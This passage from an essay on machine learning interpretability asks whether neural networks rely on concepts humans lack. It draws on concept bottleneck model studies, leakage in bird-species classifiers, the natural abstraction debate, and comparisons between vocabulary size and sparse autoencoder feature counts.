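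Combining concepts cannot supply information that is missing from all of them. If two flowers differ only in their ultraviolet markings, no combination of the colours we can see will tell them apart. Networks can combine features too, so it would be unfair to count every combination people could make but only a network's basic features.

The objection is much stronger for short combinations. People easily understand "a running shoe with a knitted upper" the first time they hear it, and they would think of it themselves if they needed it. Many of the unfamiliar cues that researchers have named are short combinations like this, such as the total length of the blood vessels in a retina. If such combinations count as human concepts before anyone has used them, the only unused concepts left are those with long descriptions and those that depend on something people cannot perceive. There might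 still be many of these, but the most convincing examples so far would no longer count.

### Cheap, reusable and shared concepts

A good concept has to be worth the effort of learning and remembering it. Cao and Yang similarly propose that a concept should save more than it takes to define. This requirement drastically reduces the number of useful concepts. In any one language, only about two billion categories can have descriptions of 30 bits or less. If these are as likely as random categories to have a correlation of 0.1 with a given label, about 1.4 million of them do, compared with 10³⁰⁵ when descriptions can be any length. Requiring a concept to be useful for several tasks would reduce the number further.

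However, how easy a concept is to use depends on who is using it. Averaging 900 brightness values is easy for a network but not for a person. People can ask what an object is for, but an image classifier trained only on labels may have no way to represent an object's purpose. So the concepts that are easy for networks could be quite different from those that are easy for people, and it isn't obvious which group is larger.

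The natural abstraction hypothesis is the most direct challenge to the speculation, because it suggests that the world may favour a small set of concepts. In a comment on Kaj_Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), jacob_cannell argues that for a given set of data, goals and constraints, there is only one best way to organise the data, apart from equivalent ways, so learners should become more alike as they approach it. Kaj_Sotala replies that AI systems would end up with human concepts only if the brain's way of organising data is also close to the best one, and if the same organisation suits both brain cells and computers. That may be true of vision, which has had a very long time to evolve, but Kaj_Sotala doubts it is true of recent activities such as abstract mathematics.

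jacob_cannell answers that the brain learns vision and mathematics with largely the same general method, so evolution need not have prepared it for each subject. Even so, people and networks usually differ in their data, goals and constraints, and the argument leaves open how many concepts the best solution contains. If it contained a million and people had found ten thousand of them, learners could all be converging on the same set while the speculation was still true.

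### Predicting through named concepts

Researchers can use a concept bottleneck model to measure how much accuracy a network loses when it has to rely on human concepts. The first part of the model scores a picture on each concept in a list, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and the second part predicts the label from these scores alone. If the listed concepts omit useful information, the model should be less accurate than a network without the bottleneck.

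*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls a set of concepts C incomplete if H(Y | C) > 0, which means that someone who knew the value of every concept would still be uncertain about the label Y. Some of this uncertainty may remain even for someone with the whole picture X, for example because the picture is blurred. When the picture determines the concepts, the information that they leave out is

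$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid X).$$

According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), real data sets usually have incomplete concepts, and models that find their concepts without human annotation still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on ImageNet100 (100 classes of object) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene) by comparing each bottleneck model with a simple classifier that used the same image network but no concepts. A language model wrote the list of concepts for each dataset.

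| Data and image network | Through named concepts | Without the bottleneck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, ResNet50 | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 points |
| ImageNet100, ResNet50 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 points |
| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder (a stronger network) | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 points |

The last row is weak evidence that human concepts are enough for recognising everyday objects. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with terms from Roman law, models of a common type still classified more than 85% of the ImageNet100 pictures correctly. Both steps in these models are weighted sums, so together they amount to a single weighted sum. With enough concepts on the list, the model can therefore make the same predictions as an ordinary classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

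Tapli and colleagues prevented this shortcut in the models in the table by making the first step more complicated. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, but it was still near 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The scores for irrelevant concepts evidently carried a lot of information about the pictures, so the scores for relevant ones may also carry more information than the concepts' names suggest.

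### What the bird scores contain

In the most detailed study of this problem, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained classifiers only on people's answers about which of 112 named attributes each photograph showed. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Standard bottleneck models, which see the photographs and are supposed to rely on the same attributes, were right 58–77% of the time.

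Saralajew and colleagues traced the extra accuracy to two sources. First, some models use information that bypasses the concept scores. One widely used type was right 67.5% of the time, but a simple classifier that saw only its concept scores was right 52.2%. Second, the scores can contain information that their names do not suggest. When the researchers let each score depend on only one patch of the picture, 33 pixels wide, the accuracy of a classifier that used the scores fell from 72% to 43%. So a score for "curved beak" in an ordinary model may partly reflect the rest of the bird.

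Blurring parts of the bird gave similar evidence. In the same widely used type of model, blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random part. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. When trained on labels that were the same for every picture of a species, the models limited to small patches often predicted wing and tail attributes from the head.

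The difference between 37.5% and 77% does not necessarily consist of concepts that people lack. Only one online worker described each photograph, often with part of the bird out of sight, and a yes-or-no answer about a "long beak" doesn't record how long it is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the 37.5% as a rough reference point and not as a ceiling. When researchers combine the answers for all the photographs of a species, each of the 200 species has a different list of attributes, so the 112 named attributes are enough to tell the species apart if someone knows the typical attributes of the bird in the picture. An experienced birdwatcher could also be familiar with much of the extra information, such as posture or body proportions.

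### Why a small loss would not refute the claim

Accuracy on one label is a poor way to count concepts, because different concepts can contain the same information about that label. If a few human concepts identify shoes 99% of the time, a model limited to those concepts loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, even if thousands of unfamiliar cues would each be useful without them. In the example of the 900 faint cues, a model could lose hundreds of them and hardly get worse. A small loss shows that the unfamiliar cues add little for this task, but there could still be many of them.

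The choice of tasks also favours human concepts. People decided what counts as a shoe or a kitchen largely by features they could see, so it isn't surprising that such features are nearly enough to predict the labels. Predicting outcomes that people did not define by appearance would be a harder test. Knee pain and judges' decisions are closer to such outcomes, and named features did not explain everything the networks predicted about them.

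The concepts in a bottleneck might not be human ones. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary classifier, which acts as a teacher, and thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. The method repeatedly looks for inputs on which the bottleneck disagrees most with the teacher, and adds the feature that best explains the difference. A language model proposes names for the features only after the selection is complete. On six collections of pictures and two of text, bottlenecks with relatively few features were about as accurate as the unrestricted classifier. This suggests that a task may need only a small number of concepts, but naming a feature afterwards doesn't show that people already had the concept. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the proposed names.

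A large loss of accuracy would be equally hard to interpret. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". It would do badly only because someone left an ordinary concept off the list. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that researchers can often recover lost accuracy by adding a side channel, an extra path that carries information outside the named concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) let a model learn unnamed variables together with the named concepts, and its predictions improved when the list was incomplete. The unnamed variables could represent scales, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of many features.

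In a better experiment, experts would study the cases that the bottleneck gets wrong, propose new concepts, and repeat this until they ran out of ideas. If a large loss remained on new data, and the concept scores contained nothing beyond what their names described, the missing information would probably depend on concepts the experts lacked. The experiment still would not show how many concepts were missing.

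### Counting words and features

The simplest comparison is between the number of words people know and the number of features researchers have found in networks, but either can be larger depending on which numbers one picks. An adult native speaker of English knows tens of thousands of words, and the largest English dictionaries have several hundred thousand entries. The sparse autoencoder that Engels and colleagues studied has about 16,000 features for one layer of a language model, and researchers have trained autoencoders with tens of millions of features for larger models.

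We can learn little about the network from the number of features, because researchers choose that number before they train the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder may find new features, but it may also split an old one into several narrower versions. Many features stand for things that already have names, and some are artifacts, so the total is not a count of concepts that people do not use.

The number of words is just as uncertain. Many words have several meanings, and many concepts, such as the annoyance of stepping in something wet in socks, take a whole phrase to express. The number of different words also keeps growing as researchers read more text, which linguists call Heaps' law. If the vocabulary grows with the square root of the amount of text, for example, a hundred times as much text contains ten times as many different words. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law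 and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects Heaps' law mathematically to the smooth improvement of language models.

A count of human concepts should also include the technical terms of every trade and science in every language, not just one person's vocabulary, because a concept needs only one user to count as human. Chemists alone have registered more than 200 million substances, more than the number of features in any of the autoencoders mentioned here. But they can name most of these by applying rules to the molecule's structure, so it is unclear whether they have 200 million concepts or a few hundred that they know how to combine.
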